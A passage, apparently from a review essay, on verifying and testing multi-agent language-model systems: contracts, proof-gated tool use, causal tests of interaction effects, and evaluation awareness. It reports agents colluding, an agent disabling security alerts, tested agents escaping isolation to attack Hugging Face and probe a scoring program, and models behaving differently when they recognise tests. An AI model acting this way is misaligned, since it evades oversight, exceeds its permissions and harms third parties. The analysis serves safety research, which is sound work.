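As a result, removing some of a system's possible behaviours can break a hyperproperty, although it cannot break a trace property. For example, if B's random bit gets stuck at 0, B still does only what it could have done before, but it now always publishes r, which it received in confidence. Replacing a model with a more predictable one could break a hyperproperty in the same way.

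Leakage, fairness and collusion can each belong to either kind, depending on how the firm words the requirement:

| Concern | Trace-safety version | Hyperproperty version |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | No agent sends the price list outside the firm | Public messages do not depend on the firm's secret price limit |
| Fairness | No supplier receives more than 600 in a day | Two bids that differ only in the supplier's name get the same decision |
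| Collusion | Agents send each other no messages about prices | No agent's bid depends on another agent's private information |

The trace-safety versions are easier to enforce and combine, but they can miss what people are worried about. Agents that never mention prices could still signal through the timing of their orders. Sometimes a strict trace-safety rule guarantees the hyperproperty, since an agent that never receives a secret can't leak it. For other requirements, such as the one about bids, a verifier can run two copies of the system side by side with different suppliers' names and check that the copies' decisions match. This turns the comparison into an ordinary property of the pair, but the pair is a much larger system to check.

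People also use "collusion" to mean that contact between agents makes prices higher than they would be without it. This is a causal claim, so testing it requires an experiment.

### Contracts that hold with a probability

Learned agents keep their contracts only most of the time. Suppose the agents have shares that add up to 1,000, no program enforces the shares, and each agent exceeds its share on 1% of days. The firm can overspend only if at least one agent breaks its contract, so the probability is at most:

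0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.03

This bound holds whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, the chance that at least one agent breaks its contract is about 0.0297. If a shared fault makes all three fail on the same days, that chance falls to 0.01, although the firm may overspend by more on those days. With the two price checkers, shared failures made harm more likely because both had to fail. Here one failure may be enough to cause harm, so shared failures make harm less frequent if each agent's failure rate stays the same.

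The bound applies only if the contracts suffice when everyone keeps them, which is not true of the three caps of 400.

The bound also weakens quickly as the group grows. For 1,000 agents that each fail with probability 0.01, the sum is 10, which is useless as a bound on a probability. To bring the sum down to 0.01, each agent must fail with probability at most 0.00001. Supporting that per-agent figure at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 independent test days without a failure. Combining bounds also lowers the guaranteed confidence, so three separate bounds at 95% confidence each guarantee only 85% confidence that all three hold.

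The test conditions must also match the agent's real surroundings. For circular contracts about trace-safety properties, the first agent to fail does so while its assumptions still hold, so the tester only has to measure failures that occur while those assumptions hold. The test conditions must therefore include the messages that the other agents send under those assumptions.

### The cost of checking agents jointly

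Without contracts, a verifier has to consider how the agents' states combine. Three agents with 10 states each have up to 1,000 joint states, and thirty such agents have up to 10^30. Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper showed in 2000 that, even for a fixed property, checking components that run together is PSPACE-complete in the size of their description. A computer can solve these problems with reasonable memory but may need an enormous amount of time.

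Contracts can replace this one huge check with thirty small ones and a proof that the contracts suffice, but someone still has to find the contracts. If the agents depend heavily on one another, their contracts' assumptions may become almost as complicated as the agents.

Determining what agents could achieve with any possible strategy is harder still. For example, a firm might ask whether two agents, each of which sees only its own messages, have a strategy that is certain to get a forbidden payment past the checks. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman developed alternating-time temporal logic for such questions. Dima and Țiplea published a proof in 2011 that no algorithm can answer every question in this logic when agents see only part of the system and remember everything they have seen. Under these conditions, a strategy must cover an unlimited number of possible histories, and a suitable game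 can force two agents with different information to imitate the steps of any computer program. An algorithm that could always tell whether a winning strategy exists could therefore also tell whether any program ever stops, which is impossible.

Several restrictions make the problem solvable again:

- Memoryless strategies: each agent's choice depends only on what it sees now. With 10 possible observations and 3 actions, an agent has 3^10, or 59,049, strategies. Two agents have about 3.5 billion pairs, which a computer can in principle check one by one.
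- Bounded memory: each agent can store only a fixed amount, so the number of strategies is again finite.
- Ordered information: the agents form a chain in which each one sees everything the next one sees.
- Public actions: every agent sees every action.

A language model reads a limited amount of text at a time, so the impossibility result strictly applies only if the model can also keep unlimited notes. Even without such notes, there are far too many possible prompts to search in practice. The result rules out a single method that works for all systems, but a verifier may still be able to prove particular systems safe.

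### A chain of three contracts

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* applies contracts to a single agent. In its example, a caregiver asks a care-home robot to visit three residents. The user layer checks the plan against instructions and policies before the robot observes anything. The operational layer uses sensor data to check whether conditions are within the range the robot is approved for, and blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The functional layer controls speed and force while the robot moves. Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption, so the reasoning isn't circular.

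The paper argues that any safe design needs three separate stages, because the information for each check becomes available at a different time. It acknowledges that a single component could make the three checks in turn, but treats this as the same three stages, hidden inside one component. The argument is therefore weaker than the title suggests, because it does not show that a single component must fail. It is still a good reason to keep the checks separate, so that an auditor can measure each one.

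The paper's calculations also need care. Its illustrative success rates for the three layers are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. Without assuming independence, the chance that all three succeed is at least:

0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77

This is the same bound as for the purchasing agents, written in terms of success. If the operational layer's rate falls to 0.75, the bound drops to 0.62, and raising the other two rates to 0.99 brings it back only to 0.73.

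The paper then adds the probabilities that pairs of layers fail together, and wrongly presents the result, 0.83, as a better lower bound. It is an upper bound, and the paper's own exact calculation gives a slightly lower value, 0.826. The mistake could be dangerous. If all three layers failed together on 10% of runs and no layer failed on any other run, the formula would give a success rate of 100%, although the true rate would be 90%.

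Another exact formula multiplies together each layer's success rate on runs where all earlier layers succeeded. It gives 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or about 0.857. Two exact formulas should agree, so the different results mean that the illustrative inputs conflict. The 0.94 implies that the first two layers fail together on about 4.3% of runs, whereas the other calculation assumes 2%. A developer would have to estimate all these rates from the same set of runs, and estimate them again after replacing the model.

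The architecture doesn't yet cover groups of agents. The paper suggests adding a layer that traces every message between agents back to an authorised person. That would help against forged instructions but would not stop three authorised agents from overspending.

### A proof for every action

Ciliberto and colleagues take a stricter approach, in which an agent may use a tool only if it supplies a formal proof that the action keeps the contract. A program called the Airlock works out what the agent must prove, checks the proof and then carries out the action. The agent can find the proof by any method, including using another AI model, because the Airlock accepts only valid proofs.

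The proof must cover every state that fits what the agent can see, and every result that the tool's description allows. Suppose the firm's limit is 1,000 and an agent can see only that the total is between 800 and 850. It proposes an order for 100, and the supplier may add a fee of up to 20. The total could reach at most 970, so a proof exists. With the same fee, an order for 140 could take the total to 1,010, so the Airlock would not release it.

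The total may also change while the agent looks for a proof. The Airlock repeats a short control routine during the search, and the proof must remain valid for a stated number of repetitions. If other charges can add at most 5 per repetition, the order for 100 stays within the limit for six repetitions, because 970 + 6 × 5 = 1,000. After that, the agent needs a new proof based on a more recent total.

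Ciliberto and colleagues prove by induction that the contract then holds at every moment, even if the agent is malicious. The contract holds at the start, and each action or control step preserves it. The proof assumes that the checker is sound, that the tools' descriptions cover everything the tools can do, that the control routine starts and keeps the system within the contract, and that the Airlock runs as designed, but it assumes nothing about the agent's reasoning.

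The result extends from the Airlock's records to the outside world only if the records describe the world correctly, the contract expresses what the parties want, and the agent cannot bypass the Airlock. For example, a travel contract might require a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. The agent could then book a useless trip and still prove that it had met the contract.

The guarantee covers safety but not progress. An agent that finds no proof does nothing, and a payment that the Airlock has approved may still fail. Deadlines are an exception, because the control routine can end the contract in time without the agent's help. Ciliberto and colleagues have checked their theorems with the proof assistant Lean, but have not yet measured whether agents can find proofs quickly and cheaply enough.

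They also show when separately verified modules, such as one for payments and one for bookings, keep their guarantees when combined. Each module comes with a description of what can change while it is idle. The combination is safe if using one module never changes another in a way that the idle module's description excludes. The theorem requires the modules to have separate records, so it suits the purchasing agents' separate shares better than their shared ledger.

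The paper covers one agent under one contract and leaves agents with shared resources to a second paper. Still, its safety theorem holds for any sequence of requests, so a firm could probably treat its three purchasing agents as one and put them behind a single Airlock with a limit of 1,000. The limit would hold, but the agents might interfere with one another. A new request replaces one that is still waiting, so an agent that sent requests constantly could keep the others from buying anything. Each purchase also makes earlier proofs unusable, so the other agents would have to start again.

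### What a learned agent can be made to guarantee

The only assurance usually available for a learned agent by itself is a failure rate measured under stated conditions. Software around the agent can guarantee trace-safety properties of its actions if every relevant action passes through that software. Dantas and colleagues found no approach in their survey that was sound, complete, scalable and faithful to the meaning of the requirements, and that also kept the agent useful. Designers therefore must decide which guarantees they need most.

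Where progress matters, the firm can add a fallback that doesn't depend on the agent. If the agent hasn't ordered essential stock by four o'clock, an ordinary program places a standard order with money that the ledger has reserved since the morning. This guarantees that the order goes out, but not that the supplier delivers it.

Confidentiality is harder to guarantee once an agent has read a secret, because it can encode the secret in its wording, its timing or its choice between permitted actions. In the travel contract that Ciliberto and colleagues describe, the agent can ask for a passport to be sent to the consulate, but it never receives the passport's contents. This protection works only when the agent can do its job without the information. An agent that negotiates purchases may need to know the most the firm will pay, and a supplier may be able to infer that figure from the agent's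 offers.

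## Whether interaction causes the failures

The three purchasing agents can break their firm's limit without exchanging any messages. Many researchers make the stronger claim that agents that are safe alone can become unsafe because of what they pass to each other. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) argues that well-aligned models can still fail collectively, because each model's output becomes another's input and small deviations can grow. The argument is conceptual, and the paper leaves experimental validation to later work.

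One bad run is enough to show that a group of agents can fail. To show that contact between the agents caused the failure, a tester has to find out what the same agents would have done without it. Suppose the purchasing agents can message one another and overspend on 5% of simulated days. The logs show them discussing a supplier's sale before every breach, so the discussion looks like the cause. The tester then blocks the messages, repeats the simulation and calculates:

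interaction effect = P(breach with contact) − P(breach without contact)

If the agents still overspend on 5% of days, contact has no effect, and the sale is the likely cause because all three agents see the same low prices. If the figure falls to 2%, contact accounts for 3 percentage points. With 1,000 independent days in each condition, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 1.6 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The logs from the first simulation are the same in both cases, so reading them more closely can't show whether contact contributes to the overspending.

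### Four kinds of interaction effect

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 197 works on the security of groups of language-model agents. They distinguish four parts that interaction can play in a failure, and each calls for its own comparison:

| Kind of effect | Role of interaction | Purchasing example | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited | Makes little difference | A supplier's false note fools an agent as often alone as in the group | The same attack on a single agent |
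| Amplified | Makes a possible failure more likely, widespread, lasting or harmful | The agent passes the note on, and all three overpay | The same attack on a single agent |
| Composition-induced | Produces a failure that no part shows alone | Two harmless notes, read by different agents, together amount to an order to skip approval | Each part alone, then the parts combined |
| Structurally multi-agent | Gives the requirement its meaning | Two checkers secretly agree to approve each other's orders | Groups that keep the relation but differ in some other way |

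A lone agent can't collude, so comparing a group with a lone agent can't show why the group colludes. If the group is two checkers, the tester has to keep both and change something else, such as whether they can talk privately before they vote.

The original overspending fault is composition-induced, because no single agent can spend 1,200. The agents are connected through the shared budget, so blocking their messages would leave the fault unchanged. A tester who removed only the messages might wrongly conclude that combining the agents played no part in the fault. The comparison is therefore informative only if the tester says which connection it removes.

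It can be difficult to remove a connection between agents without changing anything else. Without messages, each agent reads less text and loses facts that other agents have looked up. Yang and colleagues warn that a design change often alters several things together, including who can talk to whom, what they share and who has authority. One remedy is to replace the messages with similar ones from an unrelated run, so that each agent reads about as much as before but nothing from the other agents in its current run.

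Few researchers make comparisons of this kind. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works that mainly evaluate the security of agent groups. In 21 of them, at least one failure could also happen to a single agent, and six of the 21 included a single-agent comparison. In 36, at least one failure had no meaningful single-agent version, and 12 of the 36 varied the relation between the agents. Some works belong to both sets.

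Thirty-nine of the 44 works tested two or more conditions, but many of these comparisons concerned a defence or a component of the attack. Such a study can show that an attack succeeds against a group without showing that it depends on there being a group. Detailed logs don't show this dependence either. Twenty of the works recorded full runs, but only one of those reconstructed which events depended on which. Even with such a reconstruction, Yang and colleagues recommend replaying the run or removing a step to test whether the apparent cause is the real one.

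### Collective bias among agents that seem unbiased

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) compares agents alone with the same agents in a population. In most of the experiments, 24 agents played a naming game. At each step, a program picked two agents at random and asked each to choose a letter from a list. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points. Otherwise, both lost 50. Each agent saw only the record of its own last five games, and its instructions didn't mention a wider population.

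Populations of all four models in the study settled on a single letter, three of them within 15 rounds. To test whether some letters won more often than others, the researchers limited the choice to Q and M. They first asked agents with no history to choose, 10,000 times for three models and 5,000 times for the fourth, and found no statistically significant preference in any model. But across 40 runs with each model, the populations favoured one of the two letters.

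To find out why, the researchers gave a single agent different histories and recorded its choices. With no history, a Llama 3.1 agent chose M 50.8% of the time. After two games, averaged over the likely histories, it chose M 56.3% of the time. The difference arose because the agent reacted to mismatches differently depending on the letter. It went back to M 84.8% of the time after a mismatch with M and then another with Q, but went back to Q only 45.1% of the time after mismatches in the reverse order.

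This small preference grows in a population. As more agents choose M, more games end in a match on M, and agents whose first game succeeded chose the same letter again 99.4% of the time. Interaction therefore caused the collective bias in the sense that it gave agents their histories and let the preference spread.

But the single agent already had the preference, and the researchers could measure it without running a population. "Unbiased alone" here means unbiased with an empty memory. Bisconti and colleagues reserve "emergent systemic risk" for properties that single-model evaluations can't reveal, so this bias would not strictly qualify. Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers must also test alignment in groups. Their results equally suggest testing single agents with the kinds of history a group would give them, which a test of an agent's contract also requires.

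Individual agents already had some of the populations' preferences before they interacted. When the list contained the whole alphabet, agents with no history overwhelmingly chose A, and the populations settled on A as well. Choosing a letter is harmless, so the study demonstrates a mechanism and not a safety failure. The researchers suggest repeating it with norms about gender or race, where a collective bias could do harm.

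### What records of failed runs can show

Much of the evidence about agents with assigned roles comes from reading records of their work. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) derived their 14 kinds of failure by closely analyzing 150 runs. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), the annotators agreed well (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). One breakdown attributes about 42% of the failures to specification and system design, about 37% to misalignment between agents, and the rest to poor checking or stopping at the wrong time.

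The categories behind the 37% describe what went wrong in a run, not what would have happened if one agent had done the whole task, so the figure may not match the share of failures that interaction causes. It could be too high, because an agent's failure to pass on a fact counts as a failure between agents, but a single agent might have forgotten the same fact halfway through a long task. It could also be too low. A vague division of roles counts as a design fault, although it may do harm only because several agents have to share the work.

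*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) sorts some of these cases by what each kind of failure requires. It compares the 14 kinds with failures in teams whose agents act for different parties and keep private information. Some failures in those teams have no counterpart among the 14 because they require separate parties, private information or separate computing environments. Three of the 14, including the loss of the conversation history, require a shared process and don't occur when each agent keeps its own context. The comparison shows which failures are possible in each kind of system, but not how often interaction causes them.

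The timing of an error provides better evidence. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,211 failed runs in which agents answered over several rounds, on tasks ranging from medical questions to coding and finance. Failures to correct an error and bad joint decisions, such as suppressing a correct minority answer, were more common than isolated mistakes in the first round. Many failures appeared only after the agents had seen one another's answers.

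This is a good reason to suspect the discussion, but a collection of failed runs leaves out the runs that discussion corrected. Suppose a group's first answers are wrong on 300 of 1,000 questions. Discussion corrects 200 of these but makes 50 right answers wrong, leaving 150 failures. Discussion has halved the number of failures, but someone who reads only the failed runs will see that a third of them began after the agents saw one another's answers, and will see none of the 200 errors that discussion corrected.

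### When contact reduces errors

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared groups with and without contact directly. They tested nine models on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, task and design, and gave every design the same tools, instructions and computing budget. Besides a single agent, they used four kinds of group:

- Independent: the agents work separately, and their outputs are joined without any comparison.
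- Decentralised: every agent can message every other, and they debate in rounds.
- Centralised: an orchestrator, which is an agent in charge of the others, divides the work and checks the results.
- Hybrid: the agents have an orchestrator and can also exchange some messages directly.

The study reports "trace-level error amplification" factors of 17.2 for independent agents and between 4.4 and 7.8 for the groups whose agents had contact. Kim and colleagues estimate these factors from the text of the runs to measure the extra work that coordination failures create, so the 17.2 doesn't mean that independent agents make 17 times as many mistakes. It is odd that agents with no means of coordinating score worst on such a measure. The factors also did not significantly predict performance once the researchers had accounted for other features of the groups.

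The ordinary failure rates differ much less. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of a group's failure rate to a single agent's at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Ratios calculated from their average success rates are mostly even closer to 1:

| Design | Tasks completed | Failure rate relative to a single agent | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
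| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

On average, then, groups with contact failed about as often as a single agent, and groups without contact failed more often. The difference was clearer for particular kinds of mistake:

| Kind of mistake | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory statements | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
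| Accumulated numerical error | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Omission of earlier information | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| Misunderstandings and conflicts between agents | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

Communication between agents reduced the first three kinds of mistake and introduced the fourth. In hybrid groups, which had the most complicated communication rules, misunderstandings and conflicts rose to 12.4%. Designs in which agents check one another's work had 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, while groups whose agents worked independently had 4.6% more.

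Interaction can look harmful or helpful depending on the comparison. On PlanCraft, a set of planning tasks in the game Minecraft, a single agent completed 56.8% of tasks, a hybrid group whose agents interacted completed 34.6%, and independent agents that didn't interact completed 17.0%. Most of these tasks have to be done step by step, so dividing them among several agents wastes effort that a single agent could spend on the solution, and interaction made up for part of that loss.

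On the financial tasks, a centralised group completed 63.1% and a single agent 34.9%. Independent agents completed about 55%, so roughly 70% of the improvement came from dividing the work and required no contact between agents. On a set of command-line tasks, centralised groups completed 27.8% and independent ones 35.0%, so contact through an orchestrator seems to have lowered the completion rate. That difference is uncertain, however, because each combination had only 20 tasks.

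The independent groups are an imperfect control because they lack both contact between agents and any comparison of answers to check the final result. Isolated agents whose answers went to a vote might have done better. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) adds that the study's predictive model does not separate the size of a task from the design of the group.

The effect of a central agent also depends on what it does. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) fitted a contagion model to the spread of errors through groups of agents. An error spread almost twice as readily when all messages passed through a hub as when agents were linked in a mesh (fitted rates of 0.67 and 0.37). By the end, it had reached all of the hub system and 98% of the mesh. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, by contrast, the orchestrator cross-checked the agents' reasoning before combining their work. A hub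 can stop an error if it checks what it receives, but it passes the error to everyone if it only relays messages, so its task may matter more than its position. Consistent with this, *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* cites one finding that groups with hierarchical oversight coped better with deliberately faulty agents than groups of equals did, and another that moderately sparse communication worked best.

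### Coordination without messages

Agents can also influence one another without exchanging messages. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) studied groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. In each round, every agent proposed a whole number, and the group succeeded if the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents didn't see one another's guesses or know the size of the group, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten react to this feedback in the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they have to react differently from one another.

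Riedl tested whether such a group has any structure beyond the behaviour of its members. One of his measures is:

S = I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(X₁₀ now; V next)]

V is the group's error and each X is one agent's guess. I(A; B) is the mutual information between A and B, the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. S is positive when the group's present state predicts its next state better than the agents' separate contributions can explain.

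Suppose two agents' guesses match in every other round and differ in the rounds between, but each agent's own guess is random. Whether the guesses match in one round determines whether they match in the next, which gives 1 bit of predictive information. Either guess alone gives none, so S is 1. Now suppose both agents always make the same guess and switch between high and low every round. The group's state still gives 1 bit, but so does each agent's guess, so S is 1 − 2 = −1. The measure can therefore miss real coordination when agents duplicate one another.

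Riedl compared each group's score with scores from shuffled versions of the same data. One shuffle mixed up which agent had made which guess. The other shifted each agent's guesses in time, which kept the agent's own pattern but broke its alignment with the other agents. Only about 3.5% of groups scored significantly higher than their shuffled versions at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce. But a joint test of all 600 groups gave overwhelming evidence of some structure, which can happen when many scores are slightly raised. The method can therefore detect coordination across hundreds of groups, but a firm couldn't rely on it to tell whether its own three agents are coordinating.

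Riedl randomly gave each of the 600 groups one of three sets of instructions, with 200 groups for each set. Agents in some groups got only the rules, others also got an invented personality, and the rest got the rules, a personality and a request to think about what the other agents might do. The guesses of three agents reliably helped to predict the group's next error only in groups that got this request. Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that the instructions changed how the agents coordinated. But the three kinds of group did not differ significantly in how often they succeeded, so more coordination is not in itself a sign of danger or benefit.

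*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) proposes this kind of analysis as a standard for claims of emergence. That standard would rule out many careless claims, but shuffling recorded guesses doesn't show what the agents would have guessed without the group's feedback. Researchers could test that by rerunning the game and giving each group the "too high" and "too low" messages from another group's game. The agents would receive the same kind of information but could no longer affect one another.

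### Changing an agent's neighbours

An experimenter can also keep the agents interacting but change which agents they interact with. In the naming game, Ashery and colleagues waited until a population had agreed on one letter and then introduced agents that always chose the other. The share needed to convert the population ranged from 2%, or one agent in 48, to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population had started with. Populations of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker letter even without such agents. Without that comparison, an observer would have wrongly attributed the change to the introduced agents.

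In 2026 the company Emergence reported that in its experiment Emergence World, agents running on Anthropic's Claude models broke no rules in a population made up only of Claude agents, but did break rules in a population that included other models. If this result holds up, an agent's clean record in one population is weak evidence of how it will behave in another, and a developer can't certify an agent without considering the other agents it will interact with.

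The strength of the evidence depends on how many separate populations the company ran, because a thousand violations in one population may all stem from a single early incident. If violations broke out in half of all populations regardless of which models they contained, a single run of each kind would have a one-in-four chance of producing a Claude population without violations and a mixed population with them. Emergence also sells agent systems, so it has a commercial interest in how people judge them, and an independent replication would be valuable.

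Even a repeatable difference would not show how the other models affected the Claude agents. They might have persuaded the Claude agents to break rules, set an example by breaking rules themselves, or used up resources the Claude agents needed. To separate the last explanation from the first two, a researcher could replace the other models with simple programs that use the same resources but send no messages and break no rules.

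### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published separate reports in August. According to METR, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

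The record is strong evidence that the agents made contact in a way the test's designers had meant to prevent. Investigators can use such a record to trace which agent posted a file and which agents later used it. Access to the group was not enough to make an agent take part, since about 500 agents with access did not.

It is harder to tell how many of the 700 agents would have attacked without interacting. They were all in the same evaluation, and METR judged that they attacked mainly to find out how its scoring program worked. Agents with similar training and the same incentive could arrive at the same plan separately, just as the purchasing agents all respond to the same sale. Even when an attack followed a message proposing it, the agents might have attacked without the message.

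To find out whether contact caused the break-in attempts, researchers would have to rerun the evaluation against a harmless copy of the target, with the agents effectively isolated from one another. If 5% of the isolated agents tried to break in, then about 60 of the 1,200 agents would have tried without any contact, and contact would be the likely reason for the other 640 of the 700 that did. If more than half of the isolated agents tried, contact would explain few of the attempts, although it might still have helped them succeed.

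The researchers would also need several runs with the message board and several without. In a third set, they could keep the board but remove every post about the attack. If the attacks then became rare, the content of the posts would be responsible. If they remained common, the researchers would have to look for the cause in the model or the evaluation.

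## Whether test results hold in deployment

Suppose the firm simulates 3,000 days of purchasing and its three agents never exceed the limit of 1,000. This is evidence that they would exceed it on fewer than about 0.1% of days, but only if the firm deploys the same agents and the days are like the simulated ones. The firm needs to know which differences between the test and real use would make the result unreliable.

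Some differences are easy to correct for. Suppose that in another test the agents overspend on 30% of days with a supplier's sale and on 0.1% of other days. If sales fall on 2% of days, the overall rate is:

0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 0.1% ≈ 0.7%

If the real market has sales on 10% of days, the firm can put that share into the formula and get about 3.1% without running another test. This works only if the agents behave on a real sale day as they did on a simulated one. If they have a new model, a longer memory or a reason to suspect a test, the 30% and 0.1% figures may both be wrong.

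### Five mismatches

Mirto and colleagues list five assumptions of simple software testing that AI agents violate. In the purchasing system, they could fail as follows:

| Mismatch | What the tester assumes | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Determinacy | Repeating a test gives the same result | With the same stock and prices, an agent chooses a different supplier each time |
| Decomposition | Tests of the parts and a few of their interactions support claims about the whole | One agent returns surplus stock on the day another orders more of it |
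| Specification | Exact properties can express the requirements | An agent must "ask about unusual orders", but nobody has defined "unusual" |
| Environment | Test conditions can stand in for real ones | The simulated supplier always replies, but a real one times out and the agent orders twice |
| Time | A system that is correct at release stays correct | A supplier starts quoting prices per box instead of per item |

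A tester can deal with the first mismatch by specifying which variations are acceptable. In one example that Mirto and colleagues constructed, an agent diagnosing an industrial drive may take its steps in any order, as long as it checks whether its readings are current before recommending a new setting.

A case at OpenAI illustrates the specification mismatch. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications, so it disabled security alerts. It would have passed a test that checked only for Slack messages.

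Several of these problems are older than AI agents. For example, programs that run in parallel can also give different results on repeated runs. Mirto and colleagues identify three problems that are new or worse with agents: nobody can list all the acceptable sequences of actions in advance, the meaning of a tool's interface can change without notice, and memory makes an agent's behaviour depend on its history. Ordinary tests still work for the conventional programs around an agent.

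Developers sometimes deliberately test models under conditions that differ from deployment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as a coding and computer-use agent without the additional safeguards the company applies in production. These tests reveal more about the model itself, but they don't measure how often the complete product fails.

### Models that recognise a test

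Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Suppose a purchasing agent breaks a rule in 0.1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 1% of other runs. If it suspects a test in 80% of test runs but only 10% of deployment runs, the tester measures a rate of 0.28%, while the rate in deployment is 0.91%. Running more tests would make the 0.28% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 0.91%.

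Many models write out their reasoning, so testers can measure how often that text mentions a test. In September 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% over training. These figures are lower bounds on how often models recognise tests, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

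Li and colleagues measured the ability more directly by showing 12 models 746 transcripts and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than that company's older ones.

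Part of the score may come from the format of the transcripts. Chats made up 76% of the test transcripts but only 56% of the real ones, so a model that labelled every chat a test would score about 0.60. Scores also depended on the wording of the questions and on which model had produced the real transcripts. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted, so the scores don't measure how often awareness of being tested changes behaviour.

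Reports on 2026 models mostly describe a rise in awareness of being tested without settling its effect on results. In June, Anthropic described significant rates of awareness in Claude Mythos 5, some of it unverbalized. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes awareness as much higher in that Google model, with evidence in both directions about its effect on the results. OpenAI's November assessment, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

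Models don't always look safer when they know they are being tested. Infobae describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respected warnings, then compared the results with similar cases in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned a test in their written reasoning in 57.0–83.7% of test cases and 4.6–23.5% of real ones, depending on the model.

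The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered more than their awareness of being tested. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for such an instruction. The study covered only six models, and the real cases matched the test approximately. Even so, testers can't assume that models behave worse in real use than in tests.

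#### Correcting for awareness

One remedy is to make tests more realistic, for example by building them from anonymised real conversations. OpenAI warns that a model may still detect inconsistencies in simulated tool replies. Newer models may also detect that a test is artificial when earlier models did not.

Testers can also suppress a model's internal patterns that represent being in a test. Anthropic tried this on Claude Opus 4.6, according to work quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model became modestly more cooperative with misuse and harmful instructions, while other results changed little. The ordinary tests may have made the model look safer than it is. Alternatively, suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises real misuse, in which case suppressing that suspicion makes it behave worse than it would in deployment. The intervention also had little effect on the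 model's unspoken awareness of being tested.

A simpler correction is to give more weight to runs in which the model shows no awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, gives an awareness rate of about 29%, based on the model's internal activity, and treats behaviour in the remaining scenarios as more reliable evidence. That is reasonable only if the two sets of scenarios are otherwise similar. If the scenarios that most tempt the model to misbehave also look most like tests, this correction would give less weight to the cases that matter most.

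All these corrections depend on detecting awareness. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimated this awareness in that model, partly because the model's written reasoning can leave things out. It also notes that most of the models judging the results came from the same family as the model under test, so they may share its assumptions. Comparing test results with records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, seems the most direct check, but a developer may not have comparable real cases before release.

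### How closely current tests resemble use

Most security tests of agent groups leave out the changes in membership that happen in real use. Of the 44 evaluations that Yang and colleagues audited, 42 fix the group's membership in advance. The other two let agents create a limited number of new agents, under a single administrator. Ten of the 44 use deception games or negotiations, and many others use artificial tasks with predefined roles. Such tests are easier to control, but they provide little evidence about how a group admits strangers, adjusts its trust in them or removes their access.

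Research on validation more generally has a similar gap. Mirto and colleagues mapped 262 papers and found that 105 mainly address behaviour, such as whether an agent completes its task, while only 14 mainly address change over time. About two-thirds of the papers use simulated environments, and a fifth use real ones. Only 15.3% study systems whose memory lasts beyond a single session.

These counts measure how much researchers have published, not how good the work is. One reviewer selected the papers, and each paper counts only under its main subject, so the 14 exclude papers that treat change as a secondary concern. The labelling is unlikely to explain the small number, since a second reviewer put only 10 papers in that category. The share has also fallen, from 7 of 53 papers published before 2025 to 7 of 209 published since.

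### What breaks a result later

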